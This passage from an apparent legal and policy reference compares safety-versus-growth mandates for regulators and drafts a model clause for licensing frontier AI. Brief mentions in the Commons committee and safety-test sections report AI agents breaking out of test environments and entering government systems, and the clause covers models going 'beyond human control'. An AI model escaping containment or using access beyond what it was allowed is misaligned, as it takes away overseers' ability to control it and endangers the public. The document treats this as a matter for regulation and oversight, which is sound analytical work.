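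### Amendment: fresh water in New Zealand

The Canadian override lasted 120 days and concerned one reactor. In New Zealand, Parliament removed a ranking from thousands of future decisions at once.

A 2020 national policy in New Zealand set a "hierarchy of obligations" for fresh water. As the NZ Herald summarised it, the health of waterways came first, people's health needs second, and economic, cultural and social uses third. The hierarchy was part of Te Mana o te Wai, a concept that recognises the fundamental importance of fresh water and links its health to that of the wider environment.

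The hierarchy did not bind every decision equally. Regional councils had to "give effect to" the policy when they wrote their plans, the same strong duty that defeated the salmon farm in *King Salmon*. When they decided individual applications for resource consents, they only had to "have regard to" it. If the local plan allowed it, a council could therefore depart from the hierarchy when it gave a farmer permission to take water.

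Even in this weaker form, the hierarchy was unpopular with the government elected in 2023. Ministers believed it was leading councils to refuse consents or attach unreasonable costs to them. The New Zealand Parliament's *Resource Management (Freshwater and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2024* removed the hierarchy from consent decisions from 25 October 2024. The exclusion was to last until the Government replaced the freshwater policy, according to the Ministry for the Environment's publication of the same title.

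A late addition to the bill also restricted councils from publishing new freshwater plans until then (RNZ, 2024). The hierarchy was strongest in plans, so without the restriction a council could have written it into a new local plan, which would then have influenced the consents that the Act was meant to exempt from the hierarchy.

Federated Farmers' *Submission on Resource Management (Freshwater and Other Matters) Amendment Bill* supported the change. Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu (2024), which represents the main Māori tribe of the South Island, called the change unacceptable and warned of further decline in water quality. Officials had little chance to test either view. The Ministry for the Environment (2024) acknowledged in its impact statement that coalition commitments and the pace of reform had limited its ability to consider all feasible options.

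The amendment may not have worked as its supporters intended. The law firm Simpson Grierson pointed out in *RMA amendments signal major change of direction for freshwater planning and consenting* that the hierarchy's third rank was the only part of the relevant clause to mention economic wellbeing. Removing the hierarchy therefore removed that mention too. Councils still had to have regard to the rest of the policy, including its general statements about the importance of water. One council told Parliament that without the hierarchy, people might read those statements in a more black-and-white way.

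A prohibition, though stronger than a ranking, was no more secure against amendment. The same Act changed section 107 of the Resource Management Act, which lists circumstances in which councils must not allow discharges into water. According to Anderson Lloyd's *Resource Management (Freshwater and Other Matters) Amendment Bill passes*, ministers announced the change in response to a High Court ruling against a regional council. Opponents have more reason to change a rule the more effectively it binds, and much as with the Tellico Dam, the legislature relaxed this prohibition after a court enforced it.

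The plan to replace the freshwater policy soon became part of a much larger reform. In December 2025 the Government introduced a Planning Bill and a Natural Environment Bill to replace the Resource Management Act. As introduced, the Natural Environment Bill relied heavily on environmental limits, which are closer to a safety threshold than to a ranking. How well these limits protect rivers will depend on who sets them and how easily that person can relax them.

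The drafters could have made the original ranking harder to ignore by requiring councils to apply it to consents as well as plans. Putting it in an Act instead of a ministerial policy would normally make it harder to remove, but would have achieved little here because Parliament legislated anyway. A drafter can at most make repeal politically harder, for example by requiring the regulator to publish its own estimate of the extra risk whenever ministers propose to weaken the safety ranking.

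### Inaction: the shrinking airline seat

A regulator can also defeat a safety-first mandate by doing nothing, and the people at risk are then much less likely than a company to get help from a court. A company that is refused a licence has a decision to challenge, a clear financial loss and usually enough money for lawyers, while a member of the public who thinks a regulator is too lax may have none of these.

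This imbalance is particularly wide in American law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, because it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that agencies must prioritize their limited resources, and that an agency that does nothing is not using coercive power against anyone. Congress can override the presumption by giving the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers.

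Anyone who sues in an American federal court must also have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that the court could remedy. A developer can easily show this when a regulator refuses to let it sell a model, but it is harder for someone who fears a small chance of a disaster that would affect everybody. In a 2007 case about tyre-pressure monitors, the federal appeals court in Washington said that people who sue over an increased risk must show both that the increase is substantial and that the resulting probability of harm is substantial. A judge might not call the 1% chance of catastrophe in the invented AI example a substantial probability, even though it would be an alarming risk for a regulator to accept.

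The British rule is more generous, because a claimant needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter. The gliding society in *Lasham* and the countryside campaigners in the Cranbrook case both got a full hearing. They lost because the courts deferred to the decision maker or read the statute narrowly, so the public's main difficulty in Britain is winning a case once it has begun.

#### Two lawsuits over seats

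Flyers Rights, an American passengers' group, wanted the FAA to set a minimum size for airline seats. Seats had been shrinking while passengers grew larger, and the group feared that people could not evacuate quickly enough in an emergency. The FAA refused to make a rule, saying that seat spacing did not affect evacuation speed.

An agency's refusal to make a rule is easier to challenge than its refusal to enforce one, because it normally has to give reasons for not making a rule. Flyers Rights won part of its case in the D.C. Circuit's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2017). Judge Millett found that the FAA had "failed to provide a plausible evidentiary basis" for its view, according to Consumerist's *Court Says FAA Must Explain Why It Won’t Do Anything* (2017). The court rejected the group's complaint about passengers' comfort, according to Justia's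 *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2017).

The victory did not produce a rule. The court sent the petition back to the FAA, which reconsidered it and refused again in July 2018, as Fortune's *FAA Says It Won't Regulate Seat Size or Legroom* (2018) reported. Courts order an agency to start making a rule only in rare circumstances, according to the cases listed in Midpage's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2017).

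Congress then required the FAA, in a law of 5 October 2018, to set minimum seat dimensions within a year. More than two years after that deadline, the FAA had not begun formal rulemaking, according to Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented Flyers Rights. Flyers Rights asked the same court to order the FAA to act.

The group lost its case against the FAA on 3 March 2023. The 2018 law required the FAA to set only the seat dimensions necessary for passengers' safety. The judges held that the FAA had no clear duty to regulate unless seats had become dangerously small, and that the group had not shown indisputably that they had. Congress had written "shall" and set a deadline, but the duty depended on a safety finding that the FAA had not made.

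#### Who has to sue

The seat law would have been much stronger if Congress had written a default minimum distance between seats into the Act, to apply until the FAA set a different one. Passengers would then have had some protection during any delay, and an airline that disliked the minimum would have had a reason to press the FAA for a decision. Congress would have had to choose a number without the FAA's expertise, but the FAA could later have corrected a bad one.

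Under a licensing system, an AI developer needs permission before it releases a model, so the model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing, and the developer can go to court to force a decision. If the developer may instead release the model unless the regulator intervenes, the public has to sue when the regulator fails to act. The choice between these two systems may therefore affect safety more than the wording that ranks safety above growth.

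A regulator can still approve too easily under a licensing system. A statute could require it to publish its reasons for each approval and to answer safety petitions by a fixed date. The statute could also give a named body, such as a safety ombudsman, the right to challenge an approval. The British Parliament could open that right to anyone. Congress has less freedom because the US Constitution limits standing to those who have suffered an injury, and Congress cannot simply declare that everyone has.

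With wider rights to sue, rivals and determined opponents could delay safe models. These rights also would not change how much courts defer to a regulator's technical judgement.

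## What do the mandates of AI oversight bodies say now?

None of the main public bodies overseeing frontier AI has a legal duty to put safety above growth. Some have no statute of their own, and most of the others collect information from developers but can't refuse a release. The European Commission can take a dangerous model off the market, but the purpose clause of the EU's AI law puts safety and innovation in the same sentence and has no rule for conflicts between them.

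### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the UK government, often before their release. It describes its mission as "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". This doesn't mention growth, but the Institute could fulfil it without making anyone safer, for example by accurately describing a danger that ministers then ignored.

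The AI Security Institute's other descriptions of itself vary. A 2025 recruitment page, *Apply to join AISI*, began with AI's "transformative opportunities to boost economic growth" and then turned to the risks. Lawyers would argue over such a difference in a statute, but it has little legal significance here because ministers can rewrite the mission whenever they like. The Institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, has since changed its name twice, and moved in 2026 from the science department to the Cabinet Office, all without an Act of Parliament.

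The Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it depends on developers for access to their models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The company decides what to do in such a disagreement. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, also pointed out to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

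Ministers have used stronger language than that in the Institute's mission. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that the Government's "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people". If Parliament put "overriding" in a regulator's statute, a court might read it as ranking safety above other aims, but a letter to a committee creates no legal duty. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, and was previously Minister for AI Opportunities. The two departments have different interests.

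*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the Government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. The next month the Institute warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the Institute was highly uncertain about this. He responded on 30 November by calling for international agreement on four "guardrails", set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026): people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should be a force for good.

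Burnham's main principle, that humans "must always retain control over AI systems", has no exception for growth. It could work as an absolute limit in a statute if the drafter defined "control". But the announcement contained no AI bill or regulator. It included a request that companies be transparent and an offer of the Institute's help. It also created a Cabinet committee, chaired by Burnham, "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", which gives the committee two goals without ranking them.

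### The EU AI Act

The purposes of the AI Act, set out in Article 1, are to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake" of trustworthy AI, "while ensuring a high level of protection" for people's health, safety and basic rights, and "supporting innovation". This text is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

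Article 1 mentions the market first, probably mainly because the EU's powers are limited. The EU adopted the Act mainly under a treaty article that lets it harmonise national rules for the single market, so it had to present the law as a market measure. A developer could argue that this order gives the market priority, but the verbs are better evidence of what legislators wanted. The law is supposed to "ensure" protection but only to "support" innovation, which suggests that a high level of protection is a minimum. The EU courts' principle that health takes precedence over economic interests would strengthen that reading. But Article 1 has no clause like the one in Britain's air traffic law that expressly gives safety priority over the regulator's other duties.

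Article 1 also does not set out how officials should decide a case. The Act defines the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, as a "function" of the European Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office is therefore not a separate regulator with its own objectives, and the Commission is responsible both for enforcing the rules and for much of the EU's policy on competitiveness.

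The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. But a provider doesn't need permission to release a model, so if the Commission does nothing, the model stays on sale.

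The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. This wording seems to leave out much of what a developer does with a powerful model inside the company. Even a firm priority for safety in Article 1 would not apply to activities outside the Act's scope.

#### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to its preamble, compliance had been a heavier burden than expected, and the amendments would ease it "without reducing the level of protection". The main purpose clause is the same as in the older text, given in the European Commission's *Article 1*. But innovation measures should now also focus on "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized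 business.

A useful model for drafters is a new provision that lets the Commission relax some requirements for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, but only if those laws protect people at least as well and the change "does not reduce the overall level of protection" under the Act. This makes the Act's existing protection the baseline for a looser rule, whereas the growth objective for British financial regulators has no baseline for judging whether such a rule still advances safety. The word "overall" is a weakness, since the Commission might argue that a gain in one area makes up for a loss in another.

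Several other changes made the law less demanding. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now have to take measures to support that understanding. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and under the preamble the provider determines what it is intended for. But a component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component. The EU also made the law stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

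The largest concession may be a delay. All of the original rules were due to apply by August 2027, but the Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, described the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and complained that Brussels had only bought time. But a delay reduces protection while it lasts, even if the eventual standard is the same. A clause against weakening safety should therefore also cover the date a protection starts.

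### The United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest American equivalent of the UK's Institute. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute. Under its founding announcement, CAISI was to advance American innovation while making sure that commercial AI systems met national security standards, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It tests models under voluntary agreements. It has no Act of its own, so a new Commerce Secretary could change its priorities as easily as the last one did.

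State laws go further but mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Office cannot refuse a release, so it never has to choose between safety and growth. The Act also gives a separate consortium the task of planning a public computing cluster to support research and innovation. This division is sensible because the officials who receive incident reports don't also have to promote the industry.

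New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, provides for an oversight office in the state's financial services department. The version legislators passed that June would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was a form of safety threshold, though the word "unreasonable" might have allowed arguments about cost. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill in return for amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

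In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking officials to draft federal legislation to override them. Although an executive order cannot repeal a state law, Congress can pre-empt one by passing legislation. Either Congress or the state's own legislature could therefore undo a state mandate that ranked safety first.

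### South Korea and Japan

The purpose clause of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists three aims without ranking them: protecting people's rights and dignity, improving their quality of life and making the country more competitive. The science ministry both promotes the industry and supervises it. Developers of the systems that require the most computing power must identify and reduce risks, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly £15,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

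Japan's AI law of 2025 leans further towards growth. Its main purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy by promoting AI. Preventing misuse is one of its guiding principles, but the law has no penalties for developers who ignore it. The Prime Minister leads the headquarters that carries out the national AI strategy.

### Proposals for a UK regulator

The Commons committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, recommends ways to fill ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The gaps include risk thresholds, the power to halt a deployment, independent checks on developers' safety claims, controls on models used inside a company, and evidence of safety before release. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. It stresses that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that the cooperation and talent its work depends on need protecting.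 This is a good reason to give the power to halt models to a different body, since companies may share less with testers who can punish them.

The report's summary does not rank safety and growth, and its title presents the guardrails as a way to get growth. But its proposals could still put safety first. If a statute set a maximum risk, required the developer to prove that its model was below it, and let a regulator stop the release without that proof, safety would outrank growth at that limit, whether or not the statute used the word "priority".

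Much would then depend on who set the limit. The committee thinks the Government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. That is more democratic than leaving the decision to officials or developers. However, a minister who could set the limit alone could also relax it alone, just as the Chancellor can redefine price stability for the Bank of England.

The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Because the duty would apply to companies, a regulator could enforce it while still having a growth objective. Any qualifying words in the duty would matter as much as the regulator's objectives. "Prevent harm" is far more demanding than "take reasonable steps to prevent harm", which would let a developer argue that a precaution cost too much.

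The Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for an AI Bill and a new regulator, with the most dangerous uses of AI banned and others regulated according to their risk. It argued that these measures need not stop AI from helping the economy grow, "where it can be done safely". Read literally, that phrase describes a safety threshold. But it comes from a report's summary, and the committee's chair also wanted regulation to be "proportionate", which could allow safety to be weighed against growth again.

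This committee was mainly worried about discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI. Its 20 recommendations would require both developers and the organisations that use their systems to carry out due diligence (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Burnham's statement was mostly about losing control of AI. Both concerns reasonably count as "safety", which the Government has defined as preventing and mitigating accidental or deliberate harms from AI (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). A regulator told only to put "safety" first could spend nearly all its time on biased recruitment software, or nearly all of it on catastrophic risks, and claim to be following its mandate.

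Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has a bill to create an AI Authority. In the version he introduced in March 2025, the Authority would have regard to a list of principles that includes safety. The list also includes the principle that any restriction should be proportionate to its benefits, taking into account its cost and whether it makes the UK more competitive. The bill does not rank these principles, so under *Tesco* the Authority would largely decide how much weight to give each one.

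Outside Parliament, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and colleagues discussed licensing for frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The paper described the problem as how to balance risks to public safety against the benefits of innovation, and did not draft a ranking of the two for the licensing body. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. A regulator would not need to rank its aims to enforce that ban, because the economic value of superintelligence would be irrelevant, but it would still need a ranking for the less capable systems it was allowed to license.

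### Should one body pursue both aims?

The usual argument for a joint remit is that people will not use AI they don't trust. The Commons committee makes this argument and cites OECD research suggesting that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the UK's output. It thinks recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, have already damaged trust. It also hopes Britain could earn money by selling its expertise in testing AI. Narayan said in oral evidence published by the UK Parliament that the country would capture the opportunity only if people adopted AI "with trust". In the Lords debate of June 2026, a supporter of regulation called it a "falsehood" that a country must choose between regulation and innovation (Parallel Parliament).

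These are good arguments for having a regulator but weaker ones for giving it both aims, because they concern cases in which safety and growth don't conflict. The £38 billion is an estimate of what AI as a whole might add, and doesn't show how much of that depends on trust, or how far trust depends on a strict regulator.

People can also trust an AI system that is unsafe. Customers notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but they cannot see a 1% chance of catastrophe. In the invented AI example, people might trust the fully released model completely until the disaster happened. A regulator that valued safety only because it encouraged adoption would have little reason to require precautions that customers would not notice, and might even have a reason to keep an alarming test result quiet.

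A better argument for a joint remit is that a body concerned only with safety may overlook what the country loses when it restricts AI. In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said that UK policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee feared that the UK would fall behind competitors and come to depend on foreign technology companies. If the UK loses its AI industry, it may also lose influence over how safely other countries build the technology.

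But the same Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, which is the main objection to a joint remit. The US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and later cut most of the Federal Aviation Administration's promotional duties for similar reasons. Boeing's influence over the aviation regulator outlasted that change, so removing a growth duty does not by itself end capture, but it does stop officials from citing the duty as a lawful reason for leniency.

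A government has to care about both safety and growth, and Burnham's Cabinet committee is a reasonable place to weigh them. There is much less reason to give both aims to a body that decides whether a particular model is safe to release, because other parts of government are already responsible for promoting growth.

The table shows the bodies and proposals side by side. Only the words in quotation marks are exact wording.

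| Body | Legal basis | Safety wording | Growth wording | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute | "a scientific understanding of the risks" | None in its mission | None |
| European Commission, including the AI Office | AI Act, amended in 2026 | "while ensuring a high level of protection" | "promote the uptake" of AI; "supporting innovation" | None stated, though "ensuring" suggests a minimum |
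| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No Act of its own | Make sure commercial systems meet security standards | Advance American innovation | None |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 (2025) | Receive reports of critical safety incidents | None for this role | None |
| New York's oversight office | RAISE Act (2025) | Oversee developers' safety disclosures | None for this role | None |
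| South Korea's science ministry | AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | Protect people's rights and dignity | Make the country more competitive | None |
| Japan's AI headquarters | AI law of 2025 | Prevent misuse | Develop the economy by promoting AI | None stated, but growth is a main purpose |
| Commons committee's proposals | Would need legislation | Set risk thresholds; make developers prevent harm | Spread AI through the economy | None in the summary, though a binding threshold would create one |
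| Human rights committee's proposed regulator | Proposed AI Bill | Ban the most dangerous uses | Growth "where it can be done safely" | A threshold, if read literally |
| Lord Holmes's proposed AI Authority | Private member's bill (2025 version) | Have regard to safety | Have regard to competitiveness | None |

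## What wording would a frontier AI oversight body need?

No major AI body has a statute that ranks safety above growth, so a drafter has to borrow wording from the laws on aircraft, reactors, wildlife and money. The model clause below is this reference's own draft for a British Act, and its numbers are placeholders for Parliament to replace.

### The model clause

> **Frontier AI: safety and growth**
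>
> (1) The primary objective of the oversight body ("the body") is to protect people from severe harm caused by frontier AI models.
>
> (2) "Severe harm" means an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, deprives at least 100,000 people of an essential service for a week, or puts a frontier model beyond human control. The event counts whether it results from training a model, using it inside the developer's organisation or releasing it.
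>
> (3) Nobody may train a frontier model, use it internally or release it without the body's permission. Permission for one activity gives no right to permission for another. Every permission ends after 12 months unless the body renews it.
>
> (4) The body may permit an activity, or renew a permission, only after it has established that the activity meets the required safety level. The applicant must supply the evidence, and the body's own staff must make the finding.
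>
> (5) Schedule 1 sets the required safety level. It states the highest permitted risk of severe harm from one activity and from all permitted activities together, and how confident the body must be that the risk is within those limits. Ministers may make the level stricter by regulations. Only an Act may relax it.
>
> (6) The body must not consider cost, profit or economic growth when it interprets or applies the required safety level, or when it advises anyone on changing it.
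>
> (7) As a secondary objective, the body must support economic growth, but only in choosing among options that meet the required safety level. When it chooses, it must also weigh the remaining risk.
>
> (8) If any other duty, whenever imposed, conflicts with subsections (1) to (6), those subsections prevail.
>
> (9) Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 does not apply to the body, and ministers may not apply it by order. Unless an Act expressly names the body, no other growth duty or ministerial steer on growth applies to it, and no minister may use a general power to relax or suspend this section.
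>
> (10) No minister may direct the body on whether to permit a particular activity, or on what conditions. A general direction may not relax the required safety level and does not affect applications made before the minister published it. Ministers may remove a member from the body, or the chair from that role, only for misconduct or incapacity.
>
> (11) If refusing or ending a permission would directly endanger life, the body may grant a temporary permission of up to 30 days without the finding in subsection (4). It may do so only if an independent assessor agrees that the direct benefits to health and safety outweigh the risk of severe harm.
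>
> (12) The body must publish its reasons at least 14 days before a permission takes effect, or at once for a temporary permission. It must state its finding on safety separately from its reasons about growth. It may withhold details that would help someone cause severe harm. It must answer any petition about safety within 60 days.
>
> (13) Any person may challenge a permission, or a failure to answer a petition, in the High Court. The court must set aside a permission if the body did not make a finding that this section requires, or if the evidence could not reasonably support it.
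>
> (14) This section binds the Crown, and anyone who takes, reviews or remakes a decision in the body's place.

### The safety test

Subsection (1) is an objective, not a have-regard duty. It refers to "severe harm" because "safety" alone could cover anything from biased recruitment software to catastrophe. Discrimination and privacy matter too, but Parliament could leave them to the regulators that already handle them.

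The definition in subsection (2) covers training and internal use because an AI agent can break out of a test environment before the developer has sold anything. The Prime Minister's Office has announced the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, and the words "beyond human control" put it in a form a court could apply. The Act would still need to define "control", because a company that loses track of a model for ten minutes has arguably lost control of it, and Parliament might not want to treat that as a catastrophe.

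Subsection (3) makes refusal the default, because the dispute over airline seats showed how little the public can do when a regulator fails to act. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* also proposes requiring a licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, with separate licences for large data centres and for applications built on licensed models. A count of calculations is a convenient way to decide who must apply, since it is fairly easy to check, but a poor way to decide who passes, because two models with the same count can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers protect them.

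Before a model is trained, nobody can know exactly what it will be able to do, so the body cannot yet judge whether it should be released. The US Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* explains that American reactor law dealt with a similar problem by requiring a separate "positive finding" of adequate protection before a company could operate the reactor it had built. Under the model clause, the finding for a training run would concern the run itself, including whether the developer could contain the AI model and prevent its theft. Having spent money on training would not entitle the developer to release the model.

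The 12-month limit deals with dangers discovered after a release, because the permission ends if the body does nothing. The limit doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights, so for such a release the body would have to estimate the risk over all the years people might use the model.

The words "only after it has ascertained" in subsection (4) come from the Habitats Regulations, under which doubt counts against approval. Similarly, Australian law on genetically modified organisms forbids the regulator to license work with an organism unless satisfied that the risks can be managed to protect people and the environment. Canada's nuclear law forbids a licence unless the applicant qualifies "in the opinion of the Commission". The model clause leaves out those words because a court might then ask only whether the regulator sincerely held the opinion. The last part of subsection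 (4) responds to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after American officials had let the manufacturer's employees do much of the certification.

Subsection (5) puts the limit in a schedule, which is an annex with the same legal force as the rest of the Act. Parliament can weigh safety against cost when it chooses the limit, as the US Supreme Court thought Congress had done for cotton dust. Ministers can only tighten the limit, unlike the Chancellor, who can tighten or loosen the definition of price stability.

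The schedule also needs a standard of confidence. Suppose the body's experts think there is an 80% chance that the true risk from a restricted release is 0.05%, and a 20% chance that it is 0.3%. Their average estimate is 0.1%:

> 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 0.1%

The average estimate of a release's risk may be within a limit of 0.2% even though there is a one-in-five chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. The body could permit that release if the Act required 75% confidence, but would have to refuse it if the Act required 95%. Applicants supply much of the evidence and have an incentive to make the average look low, so a legislator has a reason to require more than an acceptable average, even though an economist might say that only the average matters. But if the Act required complete certainty, the body could never permit anything.

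The limit on total risk prevents many small risks from adding up to a large one. A limit of 0.5% a year would allow five releases at 0.1% each. The first five applicants would then use up the whole allowance, even if the sixth had a more valuable model. To avoid this, the body could consider applications in batches and use subsection (7) to choose between them.

Subsection (6) covers interpretation and advice as well as individual decisions, because the American nuclear regulator once tried to take cost into account when it redefined the standard.

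### Growth and competing duties

Subsection (7) sets a safety threshold and provides for balancing below it. Unlike the growth objective for British financial regulators, it requires the body to weigh the remaining risk.

A legislature that feared regulatory capture could leave growth out of the mandate and let a government department promote the industry. The case for including growth is that a body with only a safety objective could refuse every application and say it was doing its job. With subsection (7), the body would have to explain, if the developer asked, why it had refused a model that met the required level.

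Subsection (8) covers "any other duty, whenever imposed" to avoid a limit in the priority clause for British air traffic, which applies only to the duties it lists. When two Acts cannot be reconciled, courts normally follow the later one, so these words could not override a later Act that clearly put growth first. They would help if the later Act were vague, because a judge could read the two Acts together and keep safety ranked above growth.

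The first sentence of subsection (9) disapplies the growth duty in the *Deregulation Act 2015* and stops ministers from restoring it by order. The rest addresses the planned Regulating for Growth Bill. Norton Rose Fulbright's *King's Speech implications for UK regulated companies and their investors* (2026) says the Bill would let ministers define growth in their steers. If it does, a minister could define growth in AI as the number of models released each year.

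The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026) quotes the Government's promise that the Bill will not undermine "regulators' operational independence". If the Government means this, it should have little objection to subsection (9). The ban on suspending the section prevents the Bill's sandbox powers from being used to set aside the safety test.

Kingman and Vadera propose a cap that would hold total regulatory costs flat from July 2024. The clause would not cover it, because a cap is neither a growth duty nor a steer. But it could force the oversight body to delay a necessary safeguard until another regulator had found a saving. If the Government adopted a cap, Parliament would need to exempt the body from it.

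### Ministers, emergencies and the courts

Subsection (10) copies a protection from Australia's regulator of genetically modified organisms, which no one can direct on whether to grant a particular licence. It also protects applications already under way, because Canada's government issued a supposedly general directive during the dispute over the Chalk River reactor. The rule on removing the chair closes the gap that let the government remove Linda Keen as president of Canada's nuclear regulator.

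Subsection (11) provides a fast procedure for temporary permissions, which was missing at Chalk River. Similarly, Australia's gene law lets a minister authorise the use of an organism in an emergency for up to six months at a time, but only after a senior official, such as the chief medical officer, advises that the threat is real and the regulator advises that the risks are manageable. The model clause leaves the decision with the oversight body and still excludes financial considerations, so a hospital's need for an AI model could justify a temporary permission, but the developer's lost sales could not.

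Subsection (12) requires separate findings on safety and growth. Such findings made the air traffic regulator's reasoning easier to check in the gliding case. The body must publish its reasons before the permission takes effect, because a court cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. Two weeks is a short time for an outsider who has never seen the model to prepare a challenge. A longer period would help challengers but delay every safe release, so Parliament might reserve it for irreversible releases.

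Subsection (13) lets anyone sue, but it adds little to the normal standard of review. A judge would still accept a finding that some experts disputed. The subsection does make the finding compulsory, so the body could not approve a model on the ground that its benefits seemed to outweigh its risks. Developers could still challenge refusals through ordinary judicial review.

Subsection (14) extends the ranking to ministers and appeal tribunals, as Australian courts have done for aviation safety. It also applies to the Government's own models. Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* binds the government too, but lets the cabinet exclude the defence department and the armed forces by order. A similar exception for AI could cover some of the most dangerous models, so an Act that included one should require another independent body to test them.

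### Two weaker drafts

A minister who wanted a shorter Act might offer either of these, which are also this reference's own drafts:

> **List of aims.** The oversight body may permit or refuse the release of a frontier model. It must promote safety, innovation, economic growth and the competitiveness of the United Kingdom.

> **Have regard.** The oversight body may permit or refuse the release of a frontier model. In deciding, it must have regard to safety.

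Both give the body the power to refuse, and a minister could describe either as putting safety at the heart of the law. In the invented example, full release of a model would bring £10 billion and a 1% risk of a £200 billion disaster, while restricted release would bring £6 billion and a 0.1% risk. Suppose the disaster counts as severe harm and Schedule 1 caps the risk at 0.2% per release.

The model clause rules out full release. The body then compares the remaining options under subsection (7). If it is confident enough in the 0.1% estimate, it permits restricted release, which is worth £5.8 billion after the expected loss. Under the list of aims, the body could lawfully choose any of the three options. If it added up gains and losses, it would choose full release, worth £8 billion, and could cite three of its four aims to justify the choice.

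The have-regard draft would also let the body choose any of the three options, once it has properly considered the 1% risk. The draft does not say what the body is for, though it looks more protective because safety is the only matter it names. Ministers could also add the growth duty by order, and the body would then have to consider both aims without any ranking between them.

The table applies the drafts to the same release, to a release whose risk nobody can establish, and to the four ways safety-first mandates have failed.

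| Test | Model clause | List of aims | "Have regard to safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented release | Restricted release | Any option; full release if the body balances | Any option, after considering the evidence |
| Risk that nobody can establish | Refusal, except for a temporary permission to protect life | Any option | Any option, if the body considers the uncertainty |
| Delegation to developers | The body's staff must make the finding, though they rely on the developer's evidence | No rule | No rule |
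| Override by ministers | Ministers cannot decide individual cases, but Parliament can | No protection against steers | No protection against steers |
| Later amendment | Only an Act can relax the limit | An Act can change the aims, but may not need to | The same |
| Inaction | Permissions end, and anyone can sue over an unanswered petition | A permission can continue indefinitely | The same |

A government has little reason to amend the weaker drafts, because they already allow a regulator to favour growth. It is more likely to amend the model clause, because that clause would sometimes stop a release that ministers wanted.

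### A version for the United States

Congress could keep the structure of the model clause but would need to change the parts on cost and lawsuits. The central provision might read:

> The Agency shall not license an activity unless it finds that the activity meets the required safety level. The Agency shall not consider cost or economic benefit in interpreting, applying or revising that level.

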